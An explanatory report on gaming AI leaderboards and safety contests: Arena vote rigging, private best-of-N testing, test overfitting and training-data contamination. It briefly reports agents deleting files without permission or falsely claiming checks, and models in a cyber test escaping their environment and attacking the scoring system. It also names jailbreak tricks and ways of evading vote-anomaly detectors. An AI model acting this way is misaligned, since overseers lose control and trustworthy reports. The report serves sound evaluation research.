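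A change of rank may also mean little statistically. Arena publishes a margin of error for each rating, and models whose margins overlap can share a rank. Readers who check those margins are harder to mislead than readers who look only at the top rank.

### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues split the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = (*N*/*m*) × account price + *N* × price per action + cost of the detector

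The attacker needs *N*/*m* accounts, rounded up, where *N* is the number of actions and *m* is how many of them one account can perform before the site stops it. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions are nearly free, so the attacker pays only for the detector, at most $440. Arena has always had some protection against bots, so it was never this easy to attack.

Login raises the price of an account, rate limits reduce *m*, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be hard for bots) raise the price of each action. Huang and colleagues didn't estimate how much these three defenses add to an attacker's costs, but they did estimate how much refusing repeated prompts adds. An attacker who needs a fresh prompt each time has to collect new answers to train the detector, which costs about $2.20 a prompt. The table applies the formula to the 45,000 prompts needed to move from second place to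 first. Only the $2.20 comes from the study, and the other prices and limits are invented.

| Defence | Assumption | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA on every prompt | $0.002 each | $90 |
| Login | $1 per account, 100 prompts each | $450 |
| Login with a phone check and a stricter limit | $5 per account, 20 prompts each | $11,250 |
| No repeated prompts | $2.20 each | $99,000 |

The last figure may be far too high. If the site rejects a prompt only after someone has voted on it, the attacker can reuse it until the target appears. The attack then needs 696 new prompts, which cost about $1,500. Min and colleagues also found that their program still raised the target's rank with prompts it hadn't been trained on, so an attacker might not have to pay for each new prompt. A developer that can look up its own model's answers doesn't need a detector.

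Another defence is to look for people who vote strangely. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely each person's votes would be if they shared the preferences of ordinary users, and flagged anyone whose votes were less likely than 99% of honest records. This easily caught an attacker who voted at random whenever the target was absent. It failed against one who followed the public ranking in those battles, because those votes resembled ordinary users' votes. The organisers could publish slightly wrong ratings to expose such an attacker, but that would also mislead honest readers. The 99% threshold could also flag about 4,800 people if all 477,000 were honest.

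Min and colleagues tried to evade the same test. When about 20% of their attacker's votes were normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. They also tested a filter that ignores any vote in which a strong favourite lost. Even when it covered every favourite with more than a 70% chance of winning, the target still rose six or seven places. The filter would also distort honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, deleting the 25% of votes that went the other way would make it appear to win every time.

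A rule that discarded a voter's next 200 votes after they gave the same response in 100 consecutive battles worked better. It removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent, but an attacker who knows the rule can get around it by varying their votes.

### What is known to have happened

All these results come from simulations, and neither team cast false votes on the live site. Both told the organisers about the weakness in late summer 2024. In the paper by Huang and colleagues, the organisers say they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and they were adding a login and another bot check.

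Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further defences. In July 2025 the organisers began limiting how many votes they kept on the most repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes. They also used a language model to find prompts meant to expose a model's identity, which accounted for less than 4% of votes. In September they started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 they applied their filters more consistently, which barely changed the rankings.

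No changelog entry up to late October 2026 mentions a rigging attempt. The organisers describe the votes removed in September 2025 as arbitrary, which could mean people clicked carelessly. But the changelog mainly lists new models and methods, so an attempt might not appear there, and a good attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter.

An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged the votes and made thousands of dollars by betting on the ranking, but this has not been confirmed. The organisers responded that their protections would filter out such votes, and the post was removed at their request.

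People have a financial motive to rig votes, because they can bet on which company or model will lead Arena's text ranking on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* lists a market on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026, with about $1.8 million traded. According to DeFi Rate, two more markets, one on each site, will settle on 31 December.

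Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a certain company ranks first. An attacker buys 50,000 contracts for $10,000, then rigs enough votes to raise the chance of winning from 20% to 70%. The expected payout rises from $10,000 to $35,000, so the scheme is worthwhile if the rigging costs less than $25,000. The attacker needs no connection to the company, and the false votes only have to remain in the count until the deadline.

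Something similar may have happened in music. Castle describes a song that briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026, while people on Kalshi were betting on whether the artist would reach number one. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the bets. Nobody has shown that a bettor bought the streams.

### Honest votes with a bias

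Ratings can also mislead when everyone votes sincerely. Readers often prefer a long, well-formatted answer, and few check each fact in it. Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It blames length, bold headings, bullet points and emojis, and says Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to exploit these tastes. Surge AI sells data labelled by people, so it gains if customers distrust free public votes. The 52% figure counts every disagreement between its staff and the voters, whatever the reason, so it doesn't measure the effect of style.

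If two models are equally good but voters choose the longer answer only 55% of the time, a model that always writes the longer one will gain a lead of about 35 points, two and a half times the lead in the 520–480 example.

Arena's adjustment, called style control, adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation. In simplified form, the rating difference in the formula becomes

*R*_A − *R*_B + *β*(*x*_A − *x*_B)

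where *x* measures a feature such as length and *β* is the number of points it is worth. The software estimates *β* from the votes along with the ratings. In the example, it would attribute the 35 points to length and rate the models equally, provided the data included enough other battles to separate the two explanations. If longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information, the adjustment may remove some real quality as well.

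The right correction can vary with the task. In August 2025, the organisers found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so they returned to unadjusted search ratings while they studied the difference. In May 2026, they corrected two more biases in battles that the site had inserted into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model they had just been using.

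Flattery is harder to correct for than length or formatting. A program can count words and headings, but it can't as easily tell whether an answer agrees with the user because the user is right. A flattering model could therefore keep its advantage after the style adjustment. In July 2026, Arena began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as preference, according to its *Product Changelog*. This should help when the flattery involves a false statement. The December betting markets use the ranking without style control, so a model still benefits there from long, heavily formatted answers.

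### If the public voted about harm

A leaderboard on which people voted for the less harmful answer would probably be easier to rig. Huang and colleagues found that requests for dangerous or illegal help were among the best prompts for identifying models, perhaps because each model refuses in its own way. Visitors to such a leaderboard would routinely send these requests, so an attacker could use them without standing out.

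Some of Arena's filters would also work badly on a harm leaderboard. Filtering out a prompt that thousands of people submit makes sense on a preference leaderboard, where repeats add little after a while, but on a harm leaderboard that prompt might be a popular jailbreak, and the organiser would want to know how each model responds to it. A filter for unusual voters relies on honest people mostly agreeing, so it could exclude someone who recognises a slur or a dangerous medical error that others miss.

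Serious harm is also rare in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 battles between two answers will include only about 20 harmful ones. In the other battles, both answers would be harmless, and people would probably choose by tone or length. An attacker could match the number of useful votes with about 20 false ones. The organiser could reduce this problem by asking about each answer separately and letting people say that neither is harmful.

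That would also give an estimate of how often each model causes harm. Bradley–Terry ratings can't provide this because they only compare models with one another, so if every model became twice as dangerous, the ranking might not change.

In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index to detect specific failures in records of AI agents at work. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found agents that deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't. This method depends less than voting does on whether a user notices the harm or likes the agent's tone. But users still choose the tasks, so someone who recognised a model could give it deliberately confusing instructions about which files it may delete.

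## How developers gain from private, repeated and selective submissions

A developer can climb a leaderboard without any false votes by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. This works even if all the versions are equally good.

### Choosing the best of several scores

Every score contains some luck. If a developer tests *N* equally good versions and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the best score will exceed the true value by an average of

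*c*_N × σ

where *c*_N is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.0 for 27. With σ at 10 rating points, the developer gains about 15 points from ten versions and 20 points from 27. An error of that size is realistic. A model on Arena would have roughly that much after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, and Arena can publish a rating after 1,000. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching 22 points for 50. Four times as many votes would halve it.

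Real versions usually differ, which makes the gain larger. If τ is the standard deviation of their true ratings on the test, the best score exceeds the average version's true rating by about *c*_N√(σ² + τ²). A share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of this is a real difference that would appear again in new votes, and the rest is luck. The table assumes that σ is 10 points and, in the last three columns, that τ is 20:

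| Versions tested | Gain if all are equal | Gain if they differ | Part that lasts | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 34 | 28 | 7 |
| 27 | 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 50 | 22 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

More votes remove the luck from the winning version's score, but its remaining advantage may still be specific to the test. If the versions differ mainly in how long or flattering their answers are, the winner will keep pleasing Arena's voters without being more accurate or safer than the others.

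### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much developers used this strategy on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined several sets of records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected battles from the live site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their developer.

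Many members of the team worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in few battles, and they learned about private testing when they asked the organisers why. Cohere therefore stood to gain from a change in the rules. Through Cohere, the team also had evidence that outsiders lacked, including the prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

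To measure the benefit of private testing, researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between those. The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only be luck. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

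They also simulated larger numbers of versions, but the paper gives inconsistent results. The gain is about 100 points for ten versions in a summary box and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. By the formula above, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 points to produce the second.

Testing private versions also gives a developer more data, because Arena sends developers the prompts their models answer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small developer Reka.

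To find out whether such data helps, they trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. The training examples were the same in number but different in origin. The copies then answered 500 questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's organisers had built from users' prompts, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a Llama model:

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
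|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. This is good evidence that training on prompts like a leaderboard's raises scores on similar prompts. It doesn't show how much the largest developers gained, since they may already have had plenty of chat data from their own users.

Singh and colleagues' last complaint was about models that Arena had almost stopped showing in battles. They counted 205, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The drop in appearances affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, a modest difference.

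Removing models can distort the ranking if users' questions change. Suppose a model is poor at general chat but good at code, and Arena retires it just before users start asking more about code. Its rating will still count its old defeats without the victories it could have earned on code. In a simulation with four models and 2,000 battles, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others too. Ratings also become unreliable if removals split the models into groups that have never been compared, either directly or through shared opponents. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in another simulation, but did not show that it had happened on Arena.

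### The organisers' reply

Arena disputed most of these findings. It said the simulated gain of 100 points came from an arbitrary choice of spread and had nothing to do with the real site. In its own simulation, the best of 50 identical versions gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14, so 11 is plausible for luck alone. Arena added that the bias fades as new users vote.

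The organisers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that Singh and colleagues confused luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is right, and the low estimate for luck is convincing. But a developer that picks the version Arena's voters like best gains a real advantage over one that enters a single version, and collecting new votes won't remove it.

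Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. This is true but doesn't contradict the experiment, which was meant to show that a developer can benefit from ordinary statistical noise by entering the same model twice.

The dispute over data shares is partly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Llama. In the current version of the paper, the two groups together have 38.6%. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that large developers happened to have many of them.

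Arena denied favouring large developers. It said that any developer could test as many private versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. However, it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear and that some developers may not have known they could.

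Finally, Arena said the training experiment's result didn't apply to its live ranking because the experiment used a fixed test, ArenaHard, with an AI judge. It is right that the size of the effect may differ on the live site. But Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results closely match Arena's own ranking, so some benefit on the live site is likely.

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's current policy:

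| Recommendation | Has Arena adopted it? |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | No. Only the developer receives the result, and it can withdraw a version before the test ends |
| Set a public limit on private versions | No. Developers can test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No. Arena can retire a model for reasons such as a newer one in the same series |
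| Sample models fairly | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena allows exceptions |
| List all retired models | Yes, since June 2025 |

The two unadopted rules at the top of the table would most directly prevent best-of-*N* selection. Arena instead labels a score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive if it tested the model anonymously before release. How well this works depends on whether the old votes still count, which the policy does not specify. Suppose the best of 27 equally good versions leads by 20 points through luck after 1,200 votes, and then receives 2,000 fresh ones. Combining all the votes would leave between seven and eight points of that lead, while using only the new ones would reduce the expected bias to zero.

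In an earlier version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. It now promises to share only portions of the data.

Arena also depends more on developers than it did as a university project. In October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Constantin reports that customers pay for Arena's evaluation service based on usage. A strict publication rule might therefore reduce its revenue if developers responded by testing less.

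### How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

A developer or contributor can also work out a hidden test's answers from its scores, even if nobody leaks the questions or answers. If a test has 4,000 yes-or-no answers and the organiser reports each entry's accuracy to five decimal places, a contributor can submit a list of guesses, then change one guess and submit again. The score rises by 0.00025 if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the contributor learns every answer after about 4,000 submissions.

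*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack. The contributor submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 400 random lists, the final entry should score about 57% on the 4,000 hidden answers. It would still score about 50% on new questions, because the contributor has learned nothing about the subject.

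Language model developers normally submit a model rather than a list of answers, so they can't use this attack directly. But they can try a change, look at the score and keep the change if the score rises. Some of the changes they keep will have raised the score only by luck.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, gives the submitter less information. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the submitter's best published score by more than a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays. Here is an example with a margin of one percentage point:

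| Submission | Measured accuracy | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0% | 70% |
| Second | 70.6% | 70% |
| Third | 69.1% | 70% |
| Fourth | 71.3% | 71% |
| Fifth | 71.8% | 71% |
| Sixth | 72.4% | 72% |

The submitter can't tell whether the second entry was slightly better than the first or the third slightly worse, so they can't identify small lucky changes and build on them. With this margin, the published score can rise only about 100 times between 0 and 100%, however many entries they submit, which limits how much they can learn about the hidden answers.

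The error guarantee concerns the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published score and the true quality of the submitter's best entry so far. After *k* submissions on a test with *n* questions, a well-chosen margin keeps this gap, with high probability, to the order of

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" proposes publishing a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. This limits the error in the best published score to the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test questions. If the organiser instead publishes every score with high precision, an attacker can produce an error of the order of √(*k*/*n*). On a test with 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the Ladder bound by only about 11% but multiplies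 √(*k*/*n*) by ten. The Ladder bound is still too loose to separate most models. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 15 percentage points after 100 submissions.

The Ladder did better in experiments than its guarantee promises. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin automatically by checking whether an improvement is large compared with its statistical error. Under the random-guess attack, its scores stayed close to the true accuracy, while precise scores became badly inflated. When they rescored a real Kaggle contest with the Ladder, using 1,785 valid submissions, the rankings hardly changed, so it didn't harm honest entrants there.

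It works less well against somebody with several accounts, who can collect information through each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a guarantee in which the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an organiser who expects ten accounts per person should plan for about ten times as many questions to keep the same accuracy. Alternatively, Blum and Hardt suggest applying the margin to each place in the ranking instead of to each account.

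### How much overfitting happens in practice

Overfitting here means doing better on a particular test than on new questions of the same kind. Kaggle contests are a good way to measure it because contributors see their scores on one part of the hidden test during the contest, and Kaggle uses another part to pick the winner. A large drop from the first score to the second suggests overfitting.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little overfitting, even in contests with as many as 35,000 submissions. The highest-scoring entries showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

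The average gap was larger in five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. One of these had not divided its questions at random, and three had between 90 and 209 questions in one part of the test. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of training settings, such as how fast the model learns, and compared the combination that scored best on the test with the one that scored best on separate data. Choosing settings by their test scores raised those scores on every task, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs. In more than 40% of runs on the image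 tasks, both methods led to the same settings.

Rankings also barely changed when everyone chose their settings using the test, but when only some did, their models had an unfair advantage. The Kaggle contests gave all participants the same kind of feedback, whereas Arena's developers differed greatly in how many private versions they tested.

Although the random-guess attack works so well, the effect is small because most contributors are trying to solve the problem, not extract the answers. Their models also tend to make similar mistakes, which gives them fewer chances to benefit from luck. Blum and Hardt add that people who abandon an idea unless it clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder rule.

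Safety tests have less of this protection because they are often small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had five questions, and the second Gray Swan contest had 41 scenarios. The benchmark built from that contest is larger, but a small group of people made most of the attempts, and some reused the same trick many times. It may therefore behave like a much smaller test, as the 4,000 brain recordings from seven people did.

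### The same choices in safety contests

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 500 attacks, and each version has a 2% chance of failing on any given attack. If their failures are independent, the version with the fewest failures will fail on about 1.1% of the attacks on average. By publishing only that result, the developer would nearly halve the model's apparent attack success rate. Related versions tend to fail on the same attacks, so the real gain would be smaller.

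The developer can also choose the settings. If attacks succeed 5% of the time on the bare model and a filter stops four-fifths of those that would succeed, the published rate falls to 1%. That is a legitimate result for a product with the filter, but it doesn't describe the risk to a business that buys access to the model without it. More reasoning time or stricter standing instructions could have a similar effect. Gray Swan reduced this problem in its second contest by asking developers to switch off their filters.

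Developers can also gain by choosing which results to quote. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded ten times as often within 15 attempts as in a single attempt. A developer that published only the single-attempt figure would be reporting an accurate number, but its model would look far more resistant to attack.

The clearest documented cases come from tests of helpfulness and coding. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the one it released for download. Arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

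The other case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix software problems. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran the test on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. According to Reiter, OpenAI had adapted the test in a way that might be defensible but made comparison with other models meaningless. A developer and an outside tester could also honestly report very different results for the same model on a safety test.

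No comparable case from a safety contest seems to be on record. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a developer that withholds a bad result has no reason to announce it. The problem could also affect Arena's new alignment ranking, a safety measure that looks for failures such as unrequested actions and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the ranking's first version, with Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth place, according to IT之家. Arena's policy lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and makes no exception for this ranking.

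### Registration, limits and publication

An organiser can ask developers to register an entry before they see any results. The record would list the exact model version, its settings and filters, the number of attempts and the main measure. If the entry is confidential, the organiser can publish a digital fingerprint of the record and reveal the details later. Outsiders could then check whether a developer had changed the conditions, and could easily notice if a registered test had no published result.

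Arena already has a limited form of this. A developer that wants a score listed at an early public release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. This rule would have covered much of the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. But Arena's April 2026 policy also let developers choose the standing instructions for a public model, so an identical model could still have behaved differently on the site. The current version of the policy no longer mentions this option.

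Submission limits reduce the benefit of luck. Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three private versions at a time. If scores have a standard error of 10 points, the best score among three equally capable versions will be about 8 points too high on average, compared with 20 for the best of 27. However, a developer could test three versions, withdraw them and enter three more, so the limit would also have to cover the total number of versions tested before a release. Limits can't prevent private testing on a benchmark that developers can download and run themselves.

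Mandatory publication deals with selection more directly. Arena applies it to public models, whose developers can't stop a test once it has begun or hide the score. If Arena extended the rule to unreleased models, people could see all 27 results and judge how unusual the best one was. But developers might stop testing early versions in public contests, and some dangerous flaws would go unnoticed for longer. A bad result for an abandoned prototype also matters little to users.

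A compromise would allow private tests during development but require a registered final test on new attacks. If a developer picked the version with the best of 27 private scores, that version's final score would not include the luck that helped it get picked. The organiser would have to publish the result of every final test, including failed ones, or developers could repeat the final test until they got a score they liked.

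## How contest data and test questions leak into training

A final test on new attacks prevents selective reporting only if the developer has not already seen them. Attacks and exam questions can reach a model's training data by several routes. Organisers choose some of these routes because they want developers to fix the flaws that contributors found.

### Routes into training

The most familiar route is the web, from which developers automatically copy much of their training text. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so a developer that excludes the original page may still collect a copy. Even a benchmark behind an access form can leak, for example when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one that was exposed to the questions.

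Quality filters can make this worse. Developers often keep only the web pages that a filter ranks highest, and some filters rank benchmark questions highly. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports a test in which researchers hid benchmark questions among ordinary web pages and ranked everything with several filters. One filter ranked the questions so high that keeping only the top 5% of pages would make a leaked question about 20 times as likely to appear in a batch of training text, because the question would remain while the collection shrank to a twentieth of its size. The team's own filter had no such effect, so developers can avoid the problem if they look for it.

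Contributors also take attacks out of contests and bring outside ones in. Gray Swan's 2025 rules let them publish their attacks 30 days after the contest, and those who want a reputation have good reason to. They can also adapt a trick they found on a forum to the contest's task and submit it, and the organiser may then count it as new even though developers have trained against it for months. Dziemian and colleagues found that two of the three most successful strategies in the second Gray Swan contest were old. One was to tell the agent to switch off its critical thinking, and the other was to offer rewards or threaten punishments.

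Organisers sometimes publish all their data. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) publicly released the dataset from a Microsoft challenge on prompt injection on Hugging Face, where researchers can study it and developers can train on it. Developers of closed models also receive test prompts whenever somebody tests their models, because the prompts pass through their servers. An organiser can ask them not to keep the prompts but can't easily check whether they comply.

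In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that keeping a test private prevents only one of five forms of contamination, in which the questions themselves enter the training data. A model may also have been trained on the document a question was based on, on the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict, or on so many similar questions that it can answer without the reasoning being tested. An agent can also find the answers during the test by searching the web or reading files the organiser left in the test environment.

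Whether prior knowledge spoils a result depends on what the test is meant to measure. A private question about a pathogen may come from a published paper in the model's training data. Remembering the paper would inflate the score on a test of scientific reasoning. The score would still be fair if the test measures what the model could tell someone planning an attack, because remembered information is as dangerous as information the model worked out.

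The last route is becoming more important as agents improve. In July 2026, models taking a test of cyberattack skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Angulo and colleagues report that OpenAI, which ran the test, at first said the models had reached an answer key. An independent investigation concluded that they had been attacking the scoring system. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings, so this single incident is weak evidence of how often such breaches happen, but it shows that cutting off internet access isn't always enough to prevent them.

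*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much leaked questions raised a small model's scores on ordinary mathematics and science tests. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 15,000 clean examples and another on about 13,700 examples that included six whole benchmarks, each repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first. The gain ranged from nothing on one mathematics contest to 18 points on another. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so a high score alone can't show whether a developer cheated or trained on more data.

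### Gray Swan's contests and their sponsors

Gray Swan publishes the set-up of its contests but withholds most of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues describe who received what after the second contest:

| Material | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Test environments and evaluation software, without the attacks | Anyone |
| 95 successful attacks on the open model Qwen | Anyone |
| The benchmark of 2,679 attacks | Gray Swan, which offers to test models on request |
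| Attacks on a partner developer's own models and on open-weight models | That developer |
| All contest data | The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI |

The 95 published attacks are the ones that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Publishing only these is responsible, because they give criminals little they could use against commercial products, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. The sample contains under 4% of the benchmark, and an outsider would learn almost nothing from seeing all 95 attacks fail on a new closed model.

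Developers help to pay for the contests, advise on their design, receive the attacks used against their own models, and then appear in later rankings. Anthropic proposed the second contest, and its models were among the most robust. There is no sign that Anthropic's role affected the result, and Claude Opus 4.5 also came first when Gray Swan replayed the same attacks on every model. Gray Swan openly told entrants in the 2025 agent competition that "you are directly helping the labs secure their models".

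Developers that receive the data may gain a larger advantage with each round. Gray Swan held the indirect prompt injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026. A developer that was a partner throughout could have attacks on its own models from all six rounds. A developer that joins now has none, and those outside the partnership have only what Gray Swan publishes. New scenarios in each round stop developers from training on the exact tasks, but some techniques carry over because a single template can work in many scenarios. A later ranking may therefore partly reflect who had the earlier data. The better-prepared model is still harder to attack with those techniques, so this needn't worry a customer choosing a model, but it matters more to anyone who takes the ranking as evidence that one company has better training methods than another.

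Gray Swan might be lenient because it needs developers' goodwill. But according to its news page, it also sells Cygnal, a product that monitors and protects AI systems in use, and alarming contest results are good advertising for Cygnal. Gray Swan told contributors in 2025 that it didn't train its own defences on their attacks.

Gray Swan uses contest contributors' techniques to train Shade, its automated attacker. Reflection AI explains this in its November 2026 report on Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection co-sponsored Gray Swan's autumn contest, in which Beam was one of the targets, and also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade. A trick that a contributor invented in an earlier contest could therefore become part of a test that Reflection paid for and whose results it published.

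The Shade tests ran throughout Beam's development, which makes sense for finding flaws while there is still time to fix them. But if Reflection also used the results to train Beam or to choose between versions, the final Shade score partly measures how well the model handles familiar attacks. The public contest is better evidence of how Beam handles new attacks, because contributors can invent ones that Shade never tried. Reflection also warns against comparing models by their Shade results on prompt injection, because Gray Swan trained that attacker against Claude models. The attacker may be better at finding Claude's weaknesses than Beam's.

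Reflection also published unflattering results. In its own two prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded against Beam more often than against five other open-weight models. A sponsor can be honest about its model, but when it also chooses the tests, readers have to rely on that honesty.

### Repair or memorisation

Training on reported flaws is a legitimate use of contest data and the main reason for collecting it. The problem starts when a developer presents the model's score on those same flaws as a prediction of how the model will handle new ones.

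Suppose a model blocks 98% of last year's attacks but only 85% of this year's, and the two sets are about equally difficult. If each set has 200 independent attacks, the gap of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about five points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 98% therefore overstates the model's resistance to new attacks. Someone with ten independent tries would get through about 18% of the time if the model blocked 98% of attacks, but about 80% of the time if it blocked 85%.

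The gap doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong or that the training was a mistake. The model may have blocked 85% of both sets before its developer trained it on the old one, in which case the training made it safer against people who copy known attacks and no less safe against anyone else. The gap also doesn't show whether the model learned the exact wording of the old attacks or the techniques behind them.

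An organiser can find out by testing the model on three kinds of attack. The numbers below are invented:

| What the model learned | Attacks the developer received | Same techniques in new words | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 98% blocked | 86% | 85% |
| The techniques | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| Something more general | 98% | 97% | 96% |

A developer in the situation in the second row could fairly say that it had fixed the reported techniques, but not that the model would block 98% of next year's attacks.

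This comparison depends on the old and new attacks being equally difficult, which is hard to arrange. New attacks tend to be stronger because contributors improve with practice. Organisers also select attacks that broke at least one model, and this year's models are harder to break than last year's. The comparison is least fair if contributors found the new attacks by trying them on the model under test, because then the new set contains only attacks that worked on that model.

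Unreliable attacks also make a repair look more effective than it is. Suppose half of the attacks that broke a model fail when repeated, as many did in Gray Swan's replay. The developer could then change nothing and still report that the model blocks 50% of known attacks on it. To measure a repair, the organiser has to run each attack several times on both the old and new versions.

One way to control for difficulty is to run both sets on a reference model that can't have trained on either and wasn't used to collect them. Suppose this model blocks 70% of the old attacks and 60% of the new ones, which suggests that the new ones are harder. Its odds of blocking an attack are 70/30, or 2.33, for the old set and 60/40, or 1.5, for the new one, a drop by a factor of 1.56. For the model under test, the odds on the new attacks are 85/15, or 5.67. Multiplying by 1.56 to remove the extra difficulty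 gives 8.8, which corresponds to blocking about 90%. The extra difficulty therefore explains five of the 13 points and leaves eight. This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models' odds equally, so using several reference models is better.

A random split avoids most of these problems. The organiser collects all the attacks at once, gives a random half to the developer, and keeps the other half for testing the next version. The halves are equally difficult on average, so any later gap between results on the two halves must come from what the developer did with its half or from chance.

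The organiser still has to decide whether to split the data by individual attack or by technique. The second Gray Swan contest included 63 near-identical attacks built on one template. If the organiser assigned attacks to the halves one by one, about 30 of these would go to the developer and the rest would stay in the test, where a model that had learned the template would block them easily. Keeping all versions of a technique in the same half gives a stricter test. It would be useful to do both, since splitting by attack shows whether a repair works on variations of a known technique, and splitting by technique shows whether it works on other techniques.

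### What studies of safety tests have found

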